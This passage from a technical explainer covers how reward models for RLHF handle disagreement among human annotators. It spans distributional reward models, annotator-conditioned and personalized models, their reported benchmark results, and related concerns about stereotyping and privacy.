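Nash learning from human feedback searches for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model it could choose, instead of fitting a single score to each response. In the five-annotator example, the resulting model would always choose A, which beats both alternatives. In the financial-aid example, it would still choose the wrong response if everyone's choices were perfectly consistent, because other content wins 80% of the votes.

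The right-hand column covers the usual case, in which developers limit how far tuning can move a language model from its starting point. Suppose β is 5, and 97% of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The remaining 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 3.6% of their comparisons, and A beats C in 3.2%. If C appears 150 times as often as A or B in the dataset, the comparisons with C largely determine the scores, and B scores higher than A.

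That error matters only if the tuned model can't write C, which has the highest score. If the starting model almost never writes C, and the limit prevents it from learning to, tuning pushes the model towards B, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of A, whose average utility is 0.19.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as when the developer samples the compared responses from the starting model. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not chosen independently.

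### Do trained reward models notice when people disagree?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct into two Bradley-Terry models, one trained on majority labels and the other on all the individual judgments. They then measured the probability each model assigned to its higher-scoring response in pairs held out from training. A probability of 50% would mean that the model scored both responses equally.

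| Type of pair (number in MultiPref, HelpSteer2) | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all judgments | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference (127, 298) | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie (141, 117) | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences (178, 147) | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Significant preference on each side (74, 69) | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
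| All pairs (500, 576) | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

An agreed preference here means no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie means most annotators called the pair a tie. The fourth row is a subset of the third.

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. Training on all the judgments lowered confidence by a similar amount on both, so the two remained almost equal. The HelpSteer2 models were only 3 to 4 percentage points less confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. All four models were less confident about ties, so their confidence partly reflected whether one response was much better, but it barely distinguished diverging pairs from agreed ones.

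The five-annotator example shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. All five annotators preferred B to C, and the model gives B an 82% chance of beating C. Only three of the five preferred A to C, yet the model gives A a 78% chance. Each prediction depends on how both responses did in all their comparisons, so a divided vote can produce almost the same prediction as a unanimous one.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not establish that this caused the result. The models had to judge new pairs from the text alone, and may not have learned which differences people disagree about. The table also shows only averages over fairly small groups of pairs, so predictions for individual pairs may be better or worse than those averages.

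The researchers also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings instead of comparisons, but this did not solve the problem. When trained on all the individual ratings, the models predicted an average gap between two responses of 0.68 points for agreed preferences and 0.57 for diverging ones. But where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 0.69, slightly larger than when they agreed.

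## Can a reward model learn how far opinions are spread?

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for a response instead of one score. A response that half of the annotators love and half hate may have the same average score as one everyone finds acceptable, but its spread should be much wider. So far, reward models have learned to predict this spread only roughly. Given one pair of responses with diverging preferences and one without, the best detector that Zhang and colleagues trained would rank the diverging pair as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

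### From one score to a bell curve

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning, and it has two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs two numbers for each response: a mean score μ, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. Together they define a bell curve. If we draw one score at random from each response's curve, the chance that A's score is higher is

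P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The square root is the combined spread of the two responses.

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A. If the standard deviations were 3 and 4, the combined spread would be 5 and the prediction would fall to 58%. A Bradley-Terry model can only predict 58% by moving the scores closer together, as if the responses were almost equally good.

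Annotators don't supply the spreads, so they have to be estimated from the recorded choices. As with a Bradley-Terry model, training fits the values that make those choices most probable, but here it fits the means and spreads together.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes a response that people either love or hate. The categorical version instead predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. To predict how often people prefer response A to response B, it adds up the probabilities of all score pairs in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. If A scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and B always scores somewhere in between, A wins 60% of the time.

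Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Above that, half of the simulated people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The model was trained only on their choices, but it correctly learned a wide spread of values for options above 0.8.

### A test with two conflicting instructions

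The researchers then tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion is hidden context because the reward model doesn't receive it. But the prompts indicated which criterion applied, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion.

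They measured the effect of hidden context with a version of explained variance:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average predicted variance)

An r² of 1 would mean that the text of the prompts and responses accounts for all the variation in scores. The lower the r², the more of that variation is due to hidden context.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
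|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness judgments only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions have a lower r² on the combined data, so they detected the conflict even though neither was given the criterion used for each pair. But r² values can be compared only within a version, because an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one column and a single criterion in the other. Part of the gap between the columns may come from a training bonus that encouraged the categorical version to spread out its predictions.

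When the researchers scored responses by the low end of the predicted spread instead of the mean, the models ranked harmful responses above safe ones less often and lost little accuracy on helpfulness.

This is an easier test than most preference datasets would provide. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels. Differences between people who follow the same instructions are harder to find because they are subtler and vary from pair to pair.

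### When two spreads fit the same choices

Choices between two responses also don't fully determine the spread. If A's mean score is 1 point above B's and the combined spread is 1, A should be chosen Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. A gap of 3 with a spread of 3 gives the same 84%. In the first case, people differ mildly about two similar responses, while in the second, A is much better on average but opinions vary widely. Collecting more votes on the pair would make the 84% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

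Comparisons with other responses can help a reward model learn the spread. Suppose response C has a mean of 2 and no spread. Response A beats C only 5% of the time if A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, but 71% of the time if A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.8. This works only if we already know C's score, because if C's mean were 6 in the second case, A would again win 5% of the time.

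*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Therefore, no number of two-way choices can determine the common scale.

Like switching from metres to feet, this doesn't affect how the responses to one prompt are ranked. It matters more when a developer wants to know which prompts divide people. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the formula would allow each prompt to have its own scale. If a prompt has only two responses, there is no third response to compare them with, and the reward model has to rely on what it learned from similar texts.

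Ties and graded preferences provide the missing information. Zhang and colleagues count a difference in scores of less than 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. With these cut-offs, the two descriptions predict very different answers:

| Annotator's answer | Gap of 1, spread of 1 | Gap of 3, spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 69% |
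| A slightly better | 38% | 11% |
| Tie | 24% | 8% |
| B slightly better | 6% | 5% |
| B significantly better | 1% | 7% |

With several judgments per pair, a developer can begin to tell which column fits. But the cut-offs assume that everyone means the same thing by "slightly". If some people in a group said "significantly" about every preference, the group's opinions would appear more spread out than they are.

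Fang and colleagues use a different kind of extra label, which records whether a response passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are at scores of 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the higher one, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold at 0 would fix only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation.

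In their experiments, however, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Each response received one overall score, which the researchers converted into a label of low, middle or high. A single score cannot show that people disagree about a response, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text.

The benefits also vary between benchmarks. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref. Accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels, 73.2% for a plain bell-curve model, and 80.4% for the bell-curve model with threshold labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a benchmark of human preferences, the same three models scored 59.3%, 57.7% and 58.2%. Much of the RewardBench gain could therefore come from information about response quality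 in DeepSeek's labels, rather than from modelling disagreement better.

### Do the predicted spreads find divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two models of their own. The first is a mean-and-variance model that uses all the graded labels. Training uses the cut-offs above to adjust the model's predictions to match the share of annotators who gave each answer.

It also drops the assumption that the scores for two responses vary independently. Suppose half of the annotators score two similar responses 1 and 2, and the other half score them 4 and 5. All of them prefer the second response. But if we draw each response's score separately, the first sometimes gets a 4 while the second gets a 2, and the formula predicts only about 68% for the second. Zhang and colleagues add a correlation ρ, so that the combined spread becomes

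√(σ_A² + σ_B² - 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

With two standard deviations of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the combined spread from 1.41 to 1. The researchers estimate ρ as the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. The share of ties is a rough proxy for correlation. In the example above, nobody calls a tie, so the estimate would be zero even though the scores rise and fall together.

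Their second model, a classifier, predicts what share of HelpSteer2's annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. To find divisive responses, they multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, and the product is high only when both scores are likely. With the mean-and-variance model, they flag pairs of responses whose spreads are large relative to the gap between their means.

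Here, AUROC measures how well a model detects diverging preferences. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without diverging preferences. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response an annotator chose.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
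|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all judgments | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance method (2023) | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

For the Bradley-Terry models, the researchers treated a small gap between two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement, but this identified disagreement no better than chance. One likely reason is that the gap should also be small when everyone agrees that the two responses are equally good.

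The new models detect diverging pairs better, with little loss of accuracy, but their detection is still weak. Suppose 24% of pairs diverge and the classifier's ratings follow a bell curve for each kind of pair. With an AUROC of 0.648, if a developer flagged the tenth of pairs rated most likely to diverge, about 44% of the flagged pairs would diverge. The developer would miss more than four in five of the diverging pairs.

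With about 500 test pairs per dataset, an AUROC has a margin of error of at least 0.05, so small differences in the table also mean little. On HelpSteer2, for example, the new mean-and-variance model may be no better at detection than the 2023 method. The 2023 method's poor accuracy is not inherent to bell curves. In the original experiment, the method matched a standard reward model on helpfulness (68.4% compared with 68.2%), and Fang and colleagues' plain bell-curve models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

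Weak detection can still help people decide what to check first. Zhang and colleagues ran their classifier on responses to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts. They read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted divisiveness. For 21 prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and 8 prompts were unclear. They did not report how common such cases are in the rest of the benchmark, so we cannot tell how much the ranking helped.

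### Spreads without a bell curve

Newer models differ mainly in the shapes of distribution they allow. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes a reward model that predicts percentiles of the score using quantile regression. For the 10th percentile, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down until about a tenth of the scores lie below it. The predicted distribution can be lopsided, but separately predicted percentiles can be inconsistent, for instance if the 30th comes out higher than the 40th.

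Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not assume that the distribution of scores has a particular shape. Their model starts with random numbers and, guided by the prompt and response, removes noise from them in ten steps to produce a set of scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Running it 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which can form several clusters.

The researchers compared these predictions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the real ones, compared with 1.03 points for a simple baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model was closer than the baseline on this measure (0.85 compared with 1.02) but slightly worse on two others.

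Predictions with several peaks were more common for responses that divided annotators. They made up 55.5% of predictions when the human ratings spanned at least two points, and 37.6% when the ratings spanned one point or less. Using the presence of several peaks as a yes-or-no test for disagreement would give an AUROC of about 0.59, which is far from reliable detection. This figure isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results because it concerns single responses rather than pairs.

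Predicting a spread doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Wang and colleagues' model averaged 66.2 across standard reward-model benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for the ordinary reward model whose language model they reused. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of about the same size, which predicts a single score but was trained on much more data, averaged 76.9.

A different approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a small set of reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. If 70% of annotators choose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, functions with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. Each function scores both responses, so the method doesn't need to estimate a correlation between the two scores. It also doesn't require annotators' identities,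 so a function need not correspond to any real person or group.

### Divided people or an uncertain model?

A wide range of scores can mean that people disagree, or that the reward model has too little data to predict what they think. If ten annotators split 5–5, the share of all potential annotators who prefer A could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. If 1,000 annotators split 500–500, the plausible range narrows to about 47% to 53%, even though the annotators are still evenly divided.

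Distributional preference learning is meant to capture disagreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the score distributions it learns need not narrow to a single score, even with unlimited data.

Bayesian reward models capture the other kind of uncertainty by learning a range of plausible values for the model's weights instead of one best value, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains. If the plausible weights give a response very different scores, the data are not enough to determine its score. In an experiment in *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), this uncertainty fell over five rounds of added data. It was also much higher for inputs unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and difference from the training data.

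Another common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The scores can be very similar on a pair that divides people, especially if all the models were trained on majority labels. They can also differ on an unfamiliar question that every annotator would answer the same way.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating a reward model's own uncertainty. In its experiments, model size and starting weights affected performance most. If models that use different uncertainty methods also differ in size or starting weights, the method may not be the reason one performs better.

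### What can a developer do with the spread?

How a developer should handle the spread depends on which kind of uncertainty it reflects. If the reward model lacks data, the developer can collect more judgments on the pairs where it is least certain. If people are divided, more judgments will measure the split more precisely but won't make either answer the clear favorite. In that case, the system could ask the user what they want, or give an answer that covers several interpretations.

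Standard evaluations can penalize a model for asking a clarifying question. Among the WildBench prompts that Zhang and colleagues inspected, six were unclear and led at least one model to ask such a question. The language model judge marked the question down in five of those six cases.

A system can also decline to choose and send the case to a person. Wang and colleagues tested this by dropping the 30% of decisions whose predicted scores overlapped most. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on pairs judged for helpfulness and from 50.8% to 57.0% on choosing correct answers to mathematical problems, but by only one percentage point on one set of coding tasks.

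The math problems have right answers, so the spread there indicated the reward model's mistakes, not differences in taste. The main results also don't include a comparison with the simplest alternative, abstaining when an ordinary reward model gives two responses similar scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain required a distribution.

If the system has to choose, it can avoid risk by scoring each response as

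μ - λσ

where λ sets the penalty for a wide spread. With λ at 0.4, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.2, so it loses to a safer response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.3. When Wang and colleagues used this rule to choose among several responses, accuracy rose in every setting, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that choosing by a lower percentile gave better responses, as judged by another reward model.

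Avoiding risk protects people from responses they would strongly dislike, but it can also remove responses that a minority needs. In the college-admissions example, the aid information has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the other content has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With λ at 0.4, the aid information scores 0.4 and the other content 0.64, so even a reward model that had learned everyone's utilities perfectly would drop the aid information.

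The predicted spread shows that opinions about the aid information vary, but not that low-income students are the ones who value it. It also doesn't show whether the same annotators dissent across pairs. To give the information to the students who need it, the system has to learn something about the person asking. One option is to supply examples of that person's choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that adjusts its scores using a few example preferences supplied while it is in use.

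## Can a model predict what each annotator would choose?

An annotator-conditioned model takes an annotator's identity, traits or past choices as input and predicts that person's judgment. When researchers simulate people with strong, opposite tastes, such models can be far more accurate than a single reward model trained on everyone's judgments pooled together. With real people, the gains are much smaller. In one careful test on two preference datasets, modelling individuals did not improve predictions beyond what the model had learned from the pooled judgments.

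### A separate output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* recommends giving each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared language model. If three of 18 annotators label a post, training on that post adjusts the shared model and those three annotators' heads.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which annotators had marked as hate speech or not. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the hate speech and raises few false alarms. A majority vote among the heads scored 59.5 against the annotators' majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, probably because each learned from only one person's labels.

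The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, and the method worked less well with less data. The heads outperformed the majority-label model on only two of the six emotions that 82 people had labelled in Reddit comments. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four, although the two models' scores still overlapped.

An annotator embedding needs fewer parameters. It represents each person as a list of numbers, which the model learns along with its other weights. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that embeddings for annotators and their labels improved results on six of eight datasets while making the model less than 1% larger. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites another 2023 experiment in which annotator embeddings did not beat a model given only the text. Both heads and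 embeddings can represent a new annotator only after the developer has trained the model on some of that person's labels.

### Do traits help?

A model can make predictions for a new annotator straight away if it uses annotators' traits instead of their individual identities. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to predict how offensive a particular person would rate a text on a scale from 0 to 4. Its input included a written description of the annotator, such as their age, race and politics, and their answers to a survey about their experiences online. Each annotator had rated 20 texts.

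| Information added to the text | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Annotator ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Traits clearly helped here, but the table does not show what they add to a good record of someone's past judgments. The IDs made predictions worse, perhaps because a language model makes better use of a description than of an arbitrary code.

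Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They added layers for annotators' demographic groups to a model that already represented individual annotators. This did not significantly improve its predictions of which content people would find toxic. Demographics may therefore help when a developer knows nothing else about a person, but add little once the model has learned from that person's own labels. Both experiments concern offensive or toxic text, so the result could differ for preferences between chatbot responses.

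### Inferring taste from four choices

Few people in a preference dataset make thousands of choices, so newer reward models are designed to infer a person's preferences from a few. Suppose half of the annotators choose long responses over short ones 80% of the time, and the other half choose short ones 80% of the time. Long responses win 50% of all comparisons, so a pooled model whose only input is length predicts 50% for every pair.

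A new person makes four choices: long, long, short, long. Someone from the long-response group is four times as likely to choose a long response as someone from the other group. The odds that the new person belongs to the long-response group are multiplied by four with each long choice and divided by four with each short one.

| Choices so far | Chance that the person is in the long-response group | Predicted chance that their next choice is long |
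|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Long | 80% | 68% |
| Long, long | 94% | 76% |
| Long, long, short | 80% | 68% |
| Long, long, short, long | 94% | 76% |

The last prediction is 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 20%, or 76%.

Four choices are enough to help because the tastes are strong. If each group chose its preferred length only 60% of the time, the same four choices would raise the prediction from 50% to just 54%. A person would need to make about 30 choices on average before the model gave their group a 90% probability, compared with about three in the original example.

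### How a latent-variable model works

In the example we knew that there were two groups and that they differed in length. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, has to discover such differences from the choices. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
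2. A small network called the encoder reads the embeddings from several of one person's past comparisons, along with which response they chose. It outputs a bell curve over possible values of a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's taste.
3. The model draws a value of z from this curve.
4. The reward model receives z together with the embedding of a new response and outputs a score, r(response, z). The same response can therefore get different scores for different people.

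The chance that this person prefers A to B follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with z included:

P(A preferred to B, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A, z) - r(B, z))))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make this loss small:

loss = -log P(chosen preferred to rejected, given z) + KL(encoder's curve, starting curve)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curve has moved from a starting curve that is the same for everyone. This discourages the encoder from giving every set of past choices its own precise code, which would let the model memorize the training data. For a new person, the encoder estimates z from their choices without any retraining.

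*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture instead. It assumes each person has an ideal response in mind and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes that the model learns from the whole population. For example, if one prototype is 50 words long and another is 350, someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 125 words and would choose a 100-word response over a 200-word one. The model measures distance in a learned space that can reflect many qualities besides length. For a new person, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights.

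LoRe (2025) scores responses with a mix of a few shared reward functions, weighted differently for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a related model with an encoder that infers a new person's weights, and how uncertain those weights are, from a few of their choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta reward modeling (MRM), which searches for a starting point from which a reward model can adapt to anyone after a little training on their choices.

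### Results with simulated people

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users, one who always chose the response with the higher helpfulness score and one who always chose the response with the higher honesty score. The scores were AI-generated and came from UltraFeedback. With GPT-2, a small language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly after seeing two to eight of the user's answers, compared with 49.8% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model. With four simulated users, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.5%, and the pooled model's was 53.5%.

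The pooled model could do little better than chance because the researchers had removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind, including VPL, simulated disagreement using features and frequencies that its authors had chosen. These tests show that a model can recover a clear difference between people, but they don't measure how often real annotators differ that way.

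Simulated users can also make the pooled model look much better. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing reward models with their own, PerSPL, on several datasets. On PersonalLLM, which has AI-written responses, the pooled model predicted 89.0% of choices by simulated users who were not in the training data, compared with 94.0% for LoRe and 95.5% for PerSPL. With simulated users based on HelpSteer2's ratings, the pooled model reached 63.2%, MRM 70.9% and PerSPL 71.2%.

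### Results with real people

Xu and colleagues also used two datasets of real people's choices. One contains comparisons of Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled examples for each person in training. The other comes from Chatbot Arena, with 25 labelled pairs for each person in training ("seen" people) and 12 for each new person ("unseen" people). The accuracies below are for other pairs that the same people judged.

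| Model | Reddit, seen people | Reddit, unseen people | Chatbot Arena, seen people | Chatbot Arena, unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, an existing reward model | 64.5% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| VPL | 57.0% | 56.9% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| PAL | 56.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 69.8% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
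| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

VPL and PAL may have scored low because they used much older and smaller language models than the rest, rather than because of their designs. MRM's gain of 5.5 percentage points for unseen people on Reddit looks substantial, but MRM did slightly worse than the pooled model on Chatbot Arena.

Even the Reddit result does not show that MRM learned individual tastes. The pooled model did no better than Skywork V2, which was not trained on these people's choices, and the pooled model's accuracy varied by several points between training runs. A personalized model could beat such a weak baseline by better learning the preferences people share. PerSPL also had the advantage of a large collection of unjudged responses, which the pooled model did not receive. It predicted which ones each person would like and trained on its most confident predictions.

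In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of whether individual tastes matter. They gave each person a set of weights with a shared part and a personal part, and trained both together. They then set all the personal parts to zero to measure how much those parts had contributed.

The test on Community Alignment used 200 people with a median of 225 preference pairs each. The model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model it was built on, but removing the parts specific to each person changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Limiting the test to people with at least 250 pairs made no difference. On PRISM, which has much less data per person, the weights learned for one person also predicted that person's choices no better than weights learned for someone else.

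The method can find individual tastes when they are strong enough. Among 60 simulated people given different tastes, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, compared with 91% for each person's own direction. The researchers also added an artificial difference between two groups to the real PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%. They caution that real preferences may be weaker than these artificial ones or take a form the method cannot represent. The null result therefore does not show that the annotators all wanted the same thing.

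They also found an error in LoRe's public code when they tried to reproduce its published results. The code formatted rejected responses as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen responses as ordinary text. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as the reward model LoRe was meant to improve.

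### Do people prefer a model tuned to their own choices?

Accuracy on old comparisons is only an indirect measure of whether personalization helps. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 people two years after they contributed to PRISM. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Two were versions of it tuned on PRISM, one on everyone's preferences together and the other with a learned vector for each participant. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

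| Chatbot | Chosen as best after one response | Rating compared with the ordinary model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | -3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from tuning on a diverse group of people. The personal vector added about 1.5 points to the ratings, and the two tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the small gain, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied.

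There was some evidence that tuning a model to an individual helped. People tended to choose longer responses, and both the individually tuned model and the pooled model wrote more than the others. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary model, while the pooled model lost much of its advantage.

The same experiment shows the danger of relying on simulated people. The researchers had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using their demographics and their own account of their values and preferences. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it read the participant's conversations and 32% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulations were much better at reproducing each chatbot's overall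 popularity, so a developer could use them to get the average right and still be wrong about most individuals.

Reward models trained on human ratings of personalized responses cannot easily replace human raters. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), such models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the paper recommends getting judgments from the person for whom the response was written.

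### How much data does each person need?

The number of labels needed from each annotator depends on the model's design and the kind of taste it has to predict. Separate heads for each annotator became more reliable when each had over 1,000 labels, while VPL needed only two to eight answers to tell apart simulated users with opposite priorities. Eldagla and colleagues tested real people, using 5, 10, 25 and 50 pairs from each new person, and found that none of these amounts gave better predictions than the shared model. With five pairs, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points because the model was fitting noise.

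Many existing datasets have too little data per annotator to predict individual choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) filtered Chatbot Arena data to find people whose preferences a model could learn. It required at least five preference pairs per person, prompts that invited different tastes, and pairs on which AI judges disagreed. Of 13,383 people, 131 remained. Results on a group selected this way may overstate how much personalization would help the average user.

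Developers can get more from limited data by grouping similar annotators. The models in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) learn one set of labels for each cluster of people who tend to agree. On subjective classification tasks, they outperformed both majority voting and separate models for every annotator. Annotators on these tasks often label many of the same texts, whereas people who each write their own prompts to a chatbot have no such overlap.

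Another option is to collect more informative answers. In simulated robot tasks, VPL needed half as many questions when it chose the ones most likely to reveal a person's taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times help a model adapt to new people, because a quick choice suggests a stronger preference than a slow one.

### Stereotyping and privacy

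Suppose 60% of doctors prefer the long answer about ibuprofen and high blood pressure. A model that knows only someone's profession would predict the long answer for every doctor and be wrong about 40% of them. Orlikowski and colleagues call this mistake the ecological fallacy, which means treating a fact about a group as if it described each member.

Using past choices instead of demographics reduces the problem but does not remove it. A mixture model may infer from four choices that someone likes long responses, then wrongly predict that they would want one in a medical emergency. The model needs to keep updating as it gets more data about the person, and it should allow for preferences that vary by situation.

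Group predictions can still be useful for questions about a group. Fleisig and colleagues also trained a model to identify which group a hateful text targets, and averaged the predicted ratings of annotators from that group. This can alert a moderator that the people targeted by a post would probably find it offensive even if most annotators did not. Jury learning also combines individual predictions, but the designer decides which annotators' predicted ratings count.

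Collecting traits also creates a privacy risk. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, over 90% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to just one annotator, so removing names would not make such a dataset anonymous. Survey questions about online experiences reduced the prediction error as much as demographics did. A developer could therefore partly reduce this risk by asking whether someone has seen toxic content online instead of asking about their sexual orientation or religion.

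People also care about how a developer learns their preferences. Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that use preferences people state or ratings they give. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits scored 53. But a record of which answers someone preferred about depression or abortion may be more sensitive than a demographic detail such as their age.

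### When inconsistency looks like taste

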